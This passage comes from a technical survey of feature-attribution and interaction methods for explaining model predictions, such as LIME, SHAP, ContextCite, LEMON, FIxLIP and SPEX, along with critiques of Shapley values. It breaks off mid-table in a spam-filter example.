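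For linear models, the limit is sensible. Each superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and its filler, and it does not depend on the kernel width. The theory for text is also encouraging. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large coefficients to these three words and nearly zero to the rest.

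On more complicated models, kernel width can change the explanation. In the racket example, the default width gives the word a coefficient of 0.81, the racket patch 0.30 and the court 0.15. As the kernel becomes very narrow, only the complete input and the masks with one missing unit still count, so the coefficients approach 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the drops in the model's output when each unit is removed alone. For one restaurant review, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory.

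The way LIME samples masks matters as much as the kernel. If an image has 100 superpixels and a coin toss decides whether to keep each one, about 96% of the masks keep between 40 and 60 of them. The surrogate is then fitted almost entirely to images with about half their content missing, and changing the kernel width can't add the nearly complete images that the sample lacks. The text version avoids this problem because it is as likely to delete two words as twenty. Sarpong and Commey say that every study should report the distribution of these altered inputs, among other choices, because it defines what "local" means.

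### Attribution as local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend LIME's idea to other methods. They define an explanation as the simple model g* that has the smallest expected error around the input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

G is the class of simple models allowed, such as linear ones. ξ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution Z (the neighbourhood), and ℓ measures the error. Han and colleagues prove that eight popular methods fit this definition with a linear g. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which tests one unit at a time, all minimise squared errors over masks and differ only in how they weight each mask. Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods use continuous changes and match the slopes of f instead of its outputs.

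On this account, SHAP and LIME can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong, because each is the best linear fit to the model in its own neighbourhood. KernelSHAP's weights come from axioms about credit, and nobody chose them to define a neighbourhood worth predicting, so a defender of Shapley values would object to judging the scores as a surrogate. But someone who uses the scores to predict the effect of removing units is already treating them as a surrogate, so it makes sense to judge them as one.

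Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error any simple model can achieve. They prove it by finding an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood that contains it. In the racket example, any linear model must predict the same total for "word alone" plus "picture alone" as for "nothing" plus "everything", since both pairs contain each unit once. The complex model's totals are 0.2 and 0.9, a gap of 0.7 across four masks, so any linear model is off by at least 0.175 on one of them. If the complex model is linear, the minimum error is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

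In their experiments, which methods best identified unimportant features depended on how the test changed the features. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when it added random noise. The data were tables on life expectancy and home loans, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about images or text, although the theorem applies to both.

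People who train a predictive model normally set some data aside to test it, but Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that does this with masks. A surrogate could therefore fit a small sample of masks well but predict the model's output on new ones badly, so an R² calculated on the original masks could be too optimistic. Even a good fit on new masks would not be enough according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about a model without further assurance that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

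### ContextCite: which sentences led to an answer

Checking the fit on new masks is essential when there are fewer masks than units. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *ContextCite* when they studied language models that answer from long documents. They wanted to know which sentences of the supplied text, or context, had led the model to write a given response.

ContextCite treats each sentence of the context as a unit and deletes sentences at random, with every subset equally likely. For each subset, it computes the probability p that the model would write the original response, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). This scale has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear model better than probabilities do. A Lasso regression then gives each sentence a coefficient, which serves as its score. Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't weight subsets by how close they are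 to the full context.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 masks for a context of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 masks. An ordinary regression with 98 coefficients can generally fit any 32 outputs perfectly, so a high R² on those masks would not be evidence that it was accurate. The Lasso can work with so few masks because most sentences don't matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, and they found few relevant sentences even in long contexts. The Lasso was accurate on held-out masks after being fitted to just a few.

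Two sentences produced most of the Antarctica response, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. A linear surrogate suits this case well. It would do worse if both sentences stated the same fact, because deleting either one alone would then change little.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores by adding up those of the sentences that each new mask keeps and checking whether the totals rank the masks in the same order as the actual probabilities. They also measure how far the probability falls when they delete the highest-scoring sentences. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries, and report that ContextCite effectively found the responsible sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses ContextCite as a baseline for approximating the effects of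 removing one sentence at a time. ContextCite's scores can differ from these effects when sentences interact, just as the word "racket" gets 0.625 from the line and 0.9 from removal.

A sentence should get a high score if it led to the model's statement, even if the model misread the sentence and the statement is false. This makes the scores useful for tracing errors, but a reader still has to check whether the sentence supports the claim.

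### LEMON: one surrogate for several modalities

LIME treats all units alike, so it has no score for an image or a text as a whole. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, extend it to combined inputs by fitting one surrogate to the units of all modalities at once. The surrogate minimises

(1/2N) Σ_i π_i ( y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij )² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ_m τ_m ‖β_m‖ + λρ Σ_j |β_j|.

The first term is LIME's weighted squared error over N masks, where y_i is the output for mask i and z_ij is 1 if the mask keeps unit j. The second term penalizes each modality m in proportion to the length of its coefficient vector β_m, and can set all of a modality's coefficients to zero. The third does the same for single units. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, ρ sets the balance between them, and τ_m corrects for the size and variability of each modality. This combination is called a sparse group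 Lasso. ‖β_m‖ is used as the modality's importance, and |β_j| as the unit's.

Qin and colleagues used questions about images from the VQA v2 dataset to compare LEMON with MM-SHAP and with DIME, a LIME-based method that also separates out interactions. The deletion score below is higher when the model's output falls faster as they remove units in order of importance. Stability is the rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs.

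| Model | Method | Deletion score | Stability | Units selected | Model calls (thousands) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 25.2 | 96.0 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 21.6 | 180.9 | 61.3 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 19.6 | 5.1 | 20.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 25.5 | 103.6 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 29.0 | 263.6 | 42.6 |

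The LEMON paper claims 35 to 67 times fewer model calls than DIME and MM-SHAP. That is correct for CLIP, but for LXMERT the paper's figures give savings of about 20 and 51 times. The absolute counts are also odd, since LEMON used 800 masks per explanation and the table lists thousands of calls. In all six rows, the reported standard deviation is about 57% of the mean, which would happen if the call counter was not reset between examples. If so, the ratios could still be right. The running times are easier to interpret and show smaller savings. LEMON was about eight times as fast as DIME on CLIP and twice as fast on LXMERT, but only 1.3 times as fast as MM-SHAP on CLIP and 1.5 times as fast on LXMERT.

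LEMON's deletion scores were close to DIME's and higher than MM-SHAP's on both models. On CLIP, however, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between averages are weak evidence, because every method's scores had a standard deviation above 2.5 across examples.

The clinical test used CaMCheX, a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs. Radiologists had marked abnormal regions on the X-rays with ellipses for the REFLACX dataset. Qin and colleagues kept only findings that the model gave a probability of at least 0.7 and that the radiologists had marked with high certainty, which left 24 cases. LEMON's eight highest-scoring superpixels covered a median of 97% of the marked area, but a median of only 41% of the highlighted evidence fell inside that area. In 23 cases, at least one of the eight superpixels met the lenient criterion of having a tenth or more of its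 area inside an ellipse.

This agreement is evidence of plausibility, but it would be evidence of faithfulness only if the model relied on the same regions as the radiologists, and nobody knows whether it does. In one case, the model gave a patient a 97.7% probability of oedema, and by far the highest-scoring word in the notes was "edema", so the model may have taken the answer from the notes. The ellipses cover only the image, so they can't be used to check this.

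Qin and colleagues acknowledge that LEMON's explanations depend on the choice of units and masks, and that they can be unstable. They attribute the instability to the random masks and the sparse surrogate, which can pick a different unit from a group of correlated ones each time. Among other remedies, they propose using more masks and taking the median over repeated runs, which would offset some of the reduction in model calls.

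## The case for scoring interactions between inputs

LEMON fits one surrogate to image and text together, but it still gives each unit a single score, which can't show that a patch matters only in combination with a word. Suppose a second model computed its output for the racket question by adding 0.6 for the word, 0.2 for the racket patch and 0.1 for the court, whatever else the input contained. Its Shapley values would be those three numbers, the same as the original model's. But without the word, the second model would still output 0.3 from the picture, while the original would output 0.

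The two heat maps would be identical, even though the second model never connects the question with the picture, which is the main thing people want a vision-language model to do. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, argue that explanations of models like CLIP can't be faithful unless they include interactions between image and text. People who take this view keep the masks and the value function of SHAP and LIME, and also score groups of units, usually pairs.

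### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Harsanyi dividends are the most direct scores. A group's dividend is the output when only that group remains, minus the dividends of all smaller groups inside it. For the word and the racket patch, this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The racket example's other dividends are 0.2 for the word, 0.4 for the word and the court, and −0.3 for all three units. These four values are the same as the amounts in the four simple tables behind the example's Shapley values.

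Dividends need no weights, and together they reproduce the output exactly for every mask. However, there are 2^d − 1 dividends for d units, and an overlap between two units can be hard to find among them. The patch and the court have a joint dividend of zero because neither has any effect without the word, so their overlap appears only in the dividend for all three.

The Shapley interaction index instead gives each pair one score that takes the other units into account:

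I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ].

The sum runs over all masks S that leave out both i and j. The second bracket is the effect of adding both units minus the effects of adding each one alone. For the word and the patch, it equals 0.8 − 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0.6 without the court and 0.9 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = 0.3 with it. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so the index is 0.45. For the patch and the court, the bracket is 0 without the word and 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.3 with it, so the index is −0.15. This index is negative because the patch and the court are partly redundant. With the word present, the patch alone adds 0.6 and the court alone adds 0.4, but together they add only 0.7.

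The Banzhaf interaction index averages the same bracket with equal weight on every mask. It equals the Shapley interaction index when there are three units, but the two differ when there are hundreds. The Shapley index gives every mask size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf index gives most of its weight to masks that keep about half of the units, because nearly all masks do. A weighted version of the Banzhaf index keeps each of the other units with probability p, so a p above 0.5 gives more weight to fuller inputs.

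| Pair | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley or Banzhaf index | Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word and racket patch | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| word and court | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| racket patch and court | 0 | −0.15 | −0.21 |

So scoring pairs still requires choosing weights. Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom don't determine the choice either, since weighted Banzhaf interactions satisfy all three for any p. Scoring pairs does improve accuracy. In the racket example, the best straight line has an R² of 0.85, and adding a term for each pair raises it to 0.99. The prediction for the word alone falls from 0.45 to 0.24, close to the actual 0.2.

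Interaction scores also depend on the scale of the output. If two risk factors each double a patient's risk, having both raises it from 1 to 4, whereas adding the two separate increases would give 3. On a logarithmic scale, the effects add up and the interaction disappears. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) therefore uses the logarithm of the risk to study models that predict survival with brain tumours. Researchers who report that a model combines its inputs should also report the scale.

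### Treating each modality as one unit

Two earlier methods separate the joint effect of image and text from their individual effects. EMAP runs the model on every combination of a text and an image in a dataset, then replaces each output with the sum of the text's average effect and the image's average effect. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need interactions for that task. DIME makes a similar split for a single prediction, then fits a separate LIME explanation to each part. This takes many model calls, and DIME was the slowest method in the LEMON comparison.

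InterSHAP treats each modality as one unit and calculates how much of the output comes from interactions between modalities. *MSCR* (2026) defines a modality's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions with the others, and the score as the interactions' share of the total. In the racket example, the text alone gives 0.2, the picture alone gives 0 and the two together give 0.9. The interaction is therefore 0.7, or 78% of the total.

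Real models have scored much lower. *InfMasking* (2026) proposes a way of training models to use interactions, which raised scores on two collections of memes, from 0.25% to 8.91% on MUTE and from 3.81% to 6.73% on MAMI. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports increases from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital data from MIMIC.

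These figures suggest that the models mostly added up evidence from separate modalities, which weakens the claim that interactions are essential. But none of the four tasks involves answering questions about images, where the text determines what to look for in the picture. A score can also be low because interactions cancel out. The 0.7 in the racket example is the sum of 0.6 and 0.4 from combining the word with parts of the picture, and −0.3 from overlap between those parts. With more overlap, the score could be close to zero even for a model that depended heavily on combining the word with the picture.

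### Pairs of patches and words

Finer units avoid some of this cancellation. In *Fine-Grained Semantically Aligned Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2022) had already used Shapley interactions between image regions and phrases to train a model. In *MultiSHAP*, Wang and Wang (2025) use them to explain predictions by scoring every pair of an image patch and a text token. They tested ViLT on questions from VQAv2, GestaltMML on facial photographs of patients with rare genetic diseases, and CLIP on captions from MSCOCO and Flickr30K. Each image had 49 patches, and each dataset contributed 500 examples. When ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the word "white" had negative interactions with the patches showing the white dog, which makes sense because a white dog is evidence for "yes".

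Wang and Wang's main summary is the synergy ratio, the share of positive interactions in the sum of all absolute values. It averaged 0.52 on VQAv2 and on the medical photographs, 0.56 on MSCOCO and 0.54 on Flickr30K. A ratio near 0.5 is hard to interpret because random errors around zero would also produce it. Large errors seem likely because, for each pair of units, the published algorithm can use only the masks that leave out both, about 32 of the 128 it draws. It also draws all masks with equal probability, which would estimate the Banzhaf index instead of the Shapley one. The ratio does seem to contain some information, since it was higher for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has many distinctive facial features (0.61), than for Angelman syndrome, which has few (0.54). To support their claim that the method captures the model's reasoning faithfully, Wang and Wang offer examples and averages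 like these, not predictions for masked inputs.

Baniecki and colleagues do test such predictions. Their method, FIxLIP, fits a constant, a score for each unit and a score for each pair of units to the model's outputs under random masks, which keep each unit with probability p. The resulting pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions. FIxLIP is designed for models like CLIP and SigLIP, which encode the image and the text separately and compare the two encodings. Any masked image can therefore be compared with any masked text, so about 1,450 masked versions of each are enough for the two million outputs that the method uses in the experiments. Baniecki and colleagues measured a twentyfold saving in the model's running time and a fivefold saving overall.

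The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, CLIP has 226 units and 25,425 pairs. By default, FIxLIP therefore scores only the 2,556 pairs among the 72 units with the largest individual scores. This could miss a unit that matters only in combination with others, if its positive and negative effects cancel out on average.

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether the scores connect words with the right objects by joining four ImageNet pictures into one image and naming up to four of the objects in the text. They measured the share of the total interaction that is correct, meaning positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the rest of the image. Random scores get 0.25. The averages for 500 inputs to CLIP with 49 patches were as follows.

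| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one score per unit) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (one score per unit) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (image-text pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The right-hand columns are weaker evidence against Shapley values than they seem. A method with one score per patch has to give a patch the same score for all four words, and that score can't be right for each of them. It was therefore clear before the test that such methods can't express which word goes with which object. The test also assumes that CLIP connects each word with its object. The column for one object is a fairer comparison, and there FIxLIP leads by 0.83 to 0.70.

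XCLIP did best with several objects. It did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues removed units from 1,000 image-caption pairs and checked how the similarity changed. They think it did poorly because it leaves out the effects of single units and the interactions within each modality. FIxLIP did better than the other methods on this removal test. A p of 0.7 worked better for the first half of the removals and 0.3 for the second half, so p is a choice of neighbourhood, much like LIME's kernel width.

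For one image and caption in the same study, the strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary heat map could have highlighted both, but it would not have shown that CLIP was matching one with the other.

### Finding interactions without listing them

Groups of more than two units make the numbers much worse, since 100 units have about 79 million groups of up to five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by writing the value function in its Fourier form:

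v(S) = Σ_G (−1)^{|S ∩ G|} F(G).

Each group G has a coefficient F(G), which the formula adds if the mask keeps an even number of the group's units and subtracts if it keeps an odd number. The racket example has eight coefficients, and the one for the word and the patch is 0.1125. Multiplying it by 4 gives their Banzhaf interaction of 0.45. Noisy outputs affect Fourier coefficients less than Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a group of ten units adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors can add up, while each Fourier coefficient is an average, in which they stay small.

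SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into bins, and it measures only the sum in each bin. Many bins contain one large coefficient, but the measurement doesn't show which group it belongs to. To identify the group, SPEX repeats the measurement with certain units switched, so that masks that kept them now remove them and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched units, so the pattern of signs across the repeats identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy lines, so the method still works if smaller coefficients disturb some of the signs. For 100 units, the standard settings need about 31,000 masks.

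Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with the language model DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with a small Llama model. The units were words or, for HotpotQA, sentences. They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per example. These are some of the averages:

| Dataset and number of units | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
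| Film reviews, 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX beat LIME in every row, by 0.05 to 0.28. An R² around 0.5 leaves about half the variation unexplained, so SPEX's list of interactions is far from complete for some of these inputs.

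Tens of thousands of masks are too many to run through a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using a second regularity, hierarchy. In samples from a film-review task and an image-caption task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and left out one unit at a time. More than 80% of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. The racket example has this structure too, since the word has an effect both alone and with the patch.

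ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a sum of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree splits on one unit at a time, so it finds a pair of interacting units most easily if one of them also has an effect alone. ProxySPEX computes the trees' Fourier coefficients from their splits, without running the original model again. It keeps the largest coefficients and may adjust them with a final regression. A simple formula converts the coefficients into Shapley values, and newer Shapley-value estimators use this conversion.

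The tests covered film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and photographs with captions from MS-COCO. Each MS-COCO input had 60 to 85 units, which were 48 image patches plus the caption's words. The model was CLIP, and the value function measured how well it distinguished each pair from other images and captions. The largest number of masks tested for these inputs was between 2,800 and 4,400.

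Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso, which fits one coefficient per unit. ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better on average, and it kept improving with more masks after the Lasso had stopped. Removing units chosen by their interactions also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the Lasso chose. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of the model calls that SPEX did for the same accuracy. These gains depend on the hierarchy, and the trees did badly in a simulation with large interactions but no effects of smaller groups.

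### What a negative R² says about SHAP

Butler and colleagues say they left SHAP out of their comparison because it is much less faithful than the Lasso, with an R² below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Their evidence comes from the SPEX experiments, where SHAP's R² was negative in 11 of 17 groups of inputs and between 0.02 and 0.62 in the other six. All of these inputs were text, so the figures don't show how faithful SHAP would be with CLIP on MS-COCO.

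Shapley values can have a negative R² without being wrong. In the shape detector example from the analysis of LIME, the shape is spread over four superpixels, and Shapley values of 1/4 each seem a fair division. But they predict 0.5 for a mask that keeps two of the four, where the detector outputs 0, and their R² over all 16 masks is −3.3. Kang and colleagues call SHAP's low figures unsurprising, because Shapley values satisfy efficiency and aren't meant to predict the outputs for other masks. The test masks also favour the other methods. Most of them remove about half of the text, like the masks used to fit SPEX and the Lasso, whereas KernelSHAP gives more weight to masks that remove very little or nearly all of it.

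Estimation error probably also contributes. Every method had a limited number of masks, and small errors in hundreds of SHAP scores can accumulate when summed. To separate the two causes, one could calculate the Shapley values from SPEX's coefficients, where these are accurate, and measure the R² of those values.

The figures are still a good reason not to use SHAP scores to predict what a model would do with half of a long text, but they don't show that the scores divide the credit badly. The comparison with the Lasso is better evidence for interactions, because the Lasso and ProxySPEX have the same target but only ProxySPEX can represent joint effects.

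### Whether people can read the result

The most practical objection to interaction scores is that nobody can read hundreds or thousands of them. LIME's defenders wanted explanations limited to a few words for the same reason. The usual reply is that the scores are sparse, meaning a small share of them accounts for most of the model's behavior. For film reviews and MS-COCO, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients reproduced the outputs as well as the full set from the trees.

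This answers the objection about computing better than the one about reading. An ordinary heat map of an MS-COCO input has one number for each of its 60 to 85 units, so 200 coefficients are more than twice as many numbers to read. They are also harder to understand, because a coefficient's effect depends on whether the mask keeps an odd or an even number of the units in its group. Harsanyi dividends are easier to explain, but one coefficient for a group of four contributes to the dividends of all 15 groups within it, so a short list of coefficients can become a longer list of dividends. Both the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers admit that interactions are hard to interpret and that better visualisations are needed.

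In practice, people look at only a few of the largest interactions. Kang and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B an image and asked what it showed. The output described a dog playing with a basketball. SHAP highlighted the dog and the ball. SPEX also found a positive interaction between them and negative ones between different parts of the dog, which suggests that these parts were redundant. A short list of interactions like this is easy to read, but it leaves out most of what made the surrogate accurate, so the R² of the full set doesn't apply to what the user sees.

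Even a few interactions can be useful for debugging. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and nobody needed to pull the lever. A final sentence added that pulling it might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer only 11.8% of the time. In the SPEX explanation, many words in the final sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and "you haven't yet" formed a significant interaction. Kang and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting the sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%, a modest gain on a single example.

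For images with text, the most readable format may be the one Baniecki and colleagues use, in which the user selects a word and sees a heat map of its interactions with the patches. This shows 196 of the 25,425 pairs at a time, in a familiar form. The user still has to know which word to select, and a map of pairs can't show effects that need three or more units.

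## The case against relying on attribution scores

Scores for pairs and groups of features match the model's outputs on masked inputs more closely than scores for single features do. Critics of feature attribution reply that even a perfect match may not help, because users want to know whether the decision would change if an applicant earned more, or whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. Users rarely want to know what the model does with an input that has parts masked.

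### Two models with the same score

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing on such questions. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, which is the efficiency axiom again. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + ... + f_d(x_d), a linear method gives feature i the score it would get if f_i were the whole model. SHAP, as usually computed, and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions, but LIME does not. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that you can infer little about a model's behaviour elsewhere from its behaviour near one input. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

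For these sums, the two conditions leave only one possible score:

φ_i = f_i(x_i) − the average of f_i over the reference inputs.

The slope of f_i at x_i, which shows what a small change would do, does not appear in it.

Suppose an image patch has a brightness of 0.5 and the filler is black. The outputs of two invented models vary with its brightness as follows, changing linearly between the points.

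| Brightness of the patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the filler) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 (the actual patch) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The patch's score is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models. Making the patch slightly brighter raises model A's output and lowers model B's. If users who see a score of 0.5 answer "it rises" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1 whatever p is, as they would for someone who never saw the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the scores can beat this sum in the worst case. Adding more features to the model doesn't help, because linearity keeps the patch's score at 0.5. Averaging over many fillers doesn't help either, because one can change model B far from the actual patch until the averages match.

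The theorems also apply to finding spurious features and to recourse, or advising people what to change to get a different decision. For spurious features, a third model could output 0 at brightness 0 and 0.5, and 1 at 0.25 and 0.75. The patch would score zero, just as if the model ignored its brightness. For recourse, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had already given the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a score of 2. The person might conclude that raising x would increase the output, but 2 is the highest output the model can give.

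The theorems do not cover LIME, but it would do no better on models A and B. With the same black filler, both models give the same output for every mask, so no method that only removes the patch can tell them apart.

The result is narrower than some summaries suggest. SHAP satisfies both of the theorems' conditions, although Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about a different limit, on ranking correlated features.) The theorems show that scores can fail, using models chosen because scores fail on them. They don't establish how often scores fail on trained networks. They also don't apply if the possible models are restricted enough. For example, if a bank only allows models whose output never falls as income rises, the direction of income's effect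 is known before anyone computes a score.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly once the user has stated the question, which can answer it better than many complex attribution methods. With the patch at a brightness of 0.55, model A outputs 0.55 and model B outputs 0.4, so one extra call answers the question. Recourse takes more calls, but often not many. If at least 1% of the changes open to a loan applicant would reverse the decision, trying 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding one.

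This works only for people who already have a question. An engineer may look at a heat map because she doesn't know what to ask, and then test whatever it highlights. The theorems are no objection to using a heat map this way, but they are a serious objection to relying on it without further tests.

### Fair shares and explanations

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the axioms have much to do with explanation. Shapley's axioms are about how to divide a payoff among players, and a fair division of an output doesn't automatically explain it. They mainly criticize the linearity axiom, which they call additivity, and quote a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

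Without this axiom, one could, for example, split the total equally among all units that ever change the output. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and in the racket example it gives 0.3 each to the word, the racket patch and the court. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it would be a bad rule for a linear model, because a feature with a large weight would get no more than one with a small weight. If the features in such a model are independent, the Shapley value of each is its weight times its distance from its average, which is what most people would expect.

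Shapley values can be just as uninformative for other models. For example, a model might multiply two independent features, each with an average of 0. If the features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1, and each gets a score of 0.5. Raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising the first by 0.1 adds only 1%. The equal scores are defensible as shares of credit, since the expected output is 0 unless both values are known, but they don't help someone decide which feature to change.

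The shares also depend on the number of units. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings only at certain temperatures and only if they have at least one of two mutations. With one mutation present, the Shapley values are 1/2 for the temperature and 1/2 for the mutation. With both present, they are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the mutations' total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Cutting an image patch in two has the same effect if either half is enough for the model to recognise the object. For tabular data, Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores without changing the predictions, so two fairness audits of effectively the same model could report different numbers.

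They also use the beetles to make a point about what people expect from an explanation. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Here they would select the temperature as the cause instead of dividing the credit, because long wings require it, whereas either mutation can replace the other. The Shapley values do rank the temperature first in this case. Choosing the comparison seems to me the harder problem.

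Shapley values explain why a model's output differs from its average output, or from its output for a filler input. Nobody looking at the racket photograph would ask why the model's answer differs from the one it gives for a grey picture and a masked question.

One can choose a more natural reference, such as a real photograph of an empty court. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores still wouldn't correspond to specific actions, because the Shapley value averages the effect of changing one input to its reference value with other effects. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

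Sarpong and Commey (2026) reply that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that its scores are meaningful only relative to them. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, so studies should report their assumptions along with the heat map. This reply concedes much of the objection. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. A list of assumptions helps an expert recognise such a setting, but it probably does little for a project manager who sees only the ranking.

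### An irrelevant word with a score

Huang and Marques-Silva first argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. Their value function v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others take every possible value.

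An invented spam filter shows both faults at once. It checks for four words, and it flags a message (output 1) in only two cases:

- the message contains "free" and "prize" but neither of the other two words
- the message contains "password" and none of the other three words

The fourth word is "unsubscribe". The message to explain contains none of the four words, so the output is 0. The absence of "password" and "free" guarantees this, because each of the two cases needs one of those words. The absence of "password" and "prize" also guarantees it. "Unsubscribe" is in neither set, so it is irrelevant.

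The Shapley value of "free" is exactly zero, although adding its absence changes the proportion of messages flagged under four of the eight masks. If the mask keeps only the absence of "prize", the filter flags one in eight of the possible messages. Adding the absence of "free" raises this to one in four, an effect of +0.125, because the only message the filter can still flag is the one with "password" alone, which doesn't contain "free". If the mask keeps only the absence of "password", adding the absence of "free" lowers the proportion from one in eight to zero, an effect of −0.125. When the mask also keeps the absence of "unsubscribe", the two effects double to +0.25 and −0.25. All four effects have the same weight, 1/12, so they cancel.

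| Word | Relevant? | Shapley value | Value after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | yes | 0 | 0.17 |
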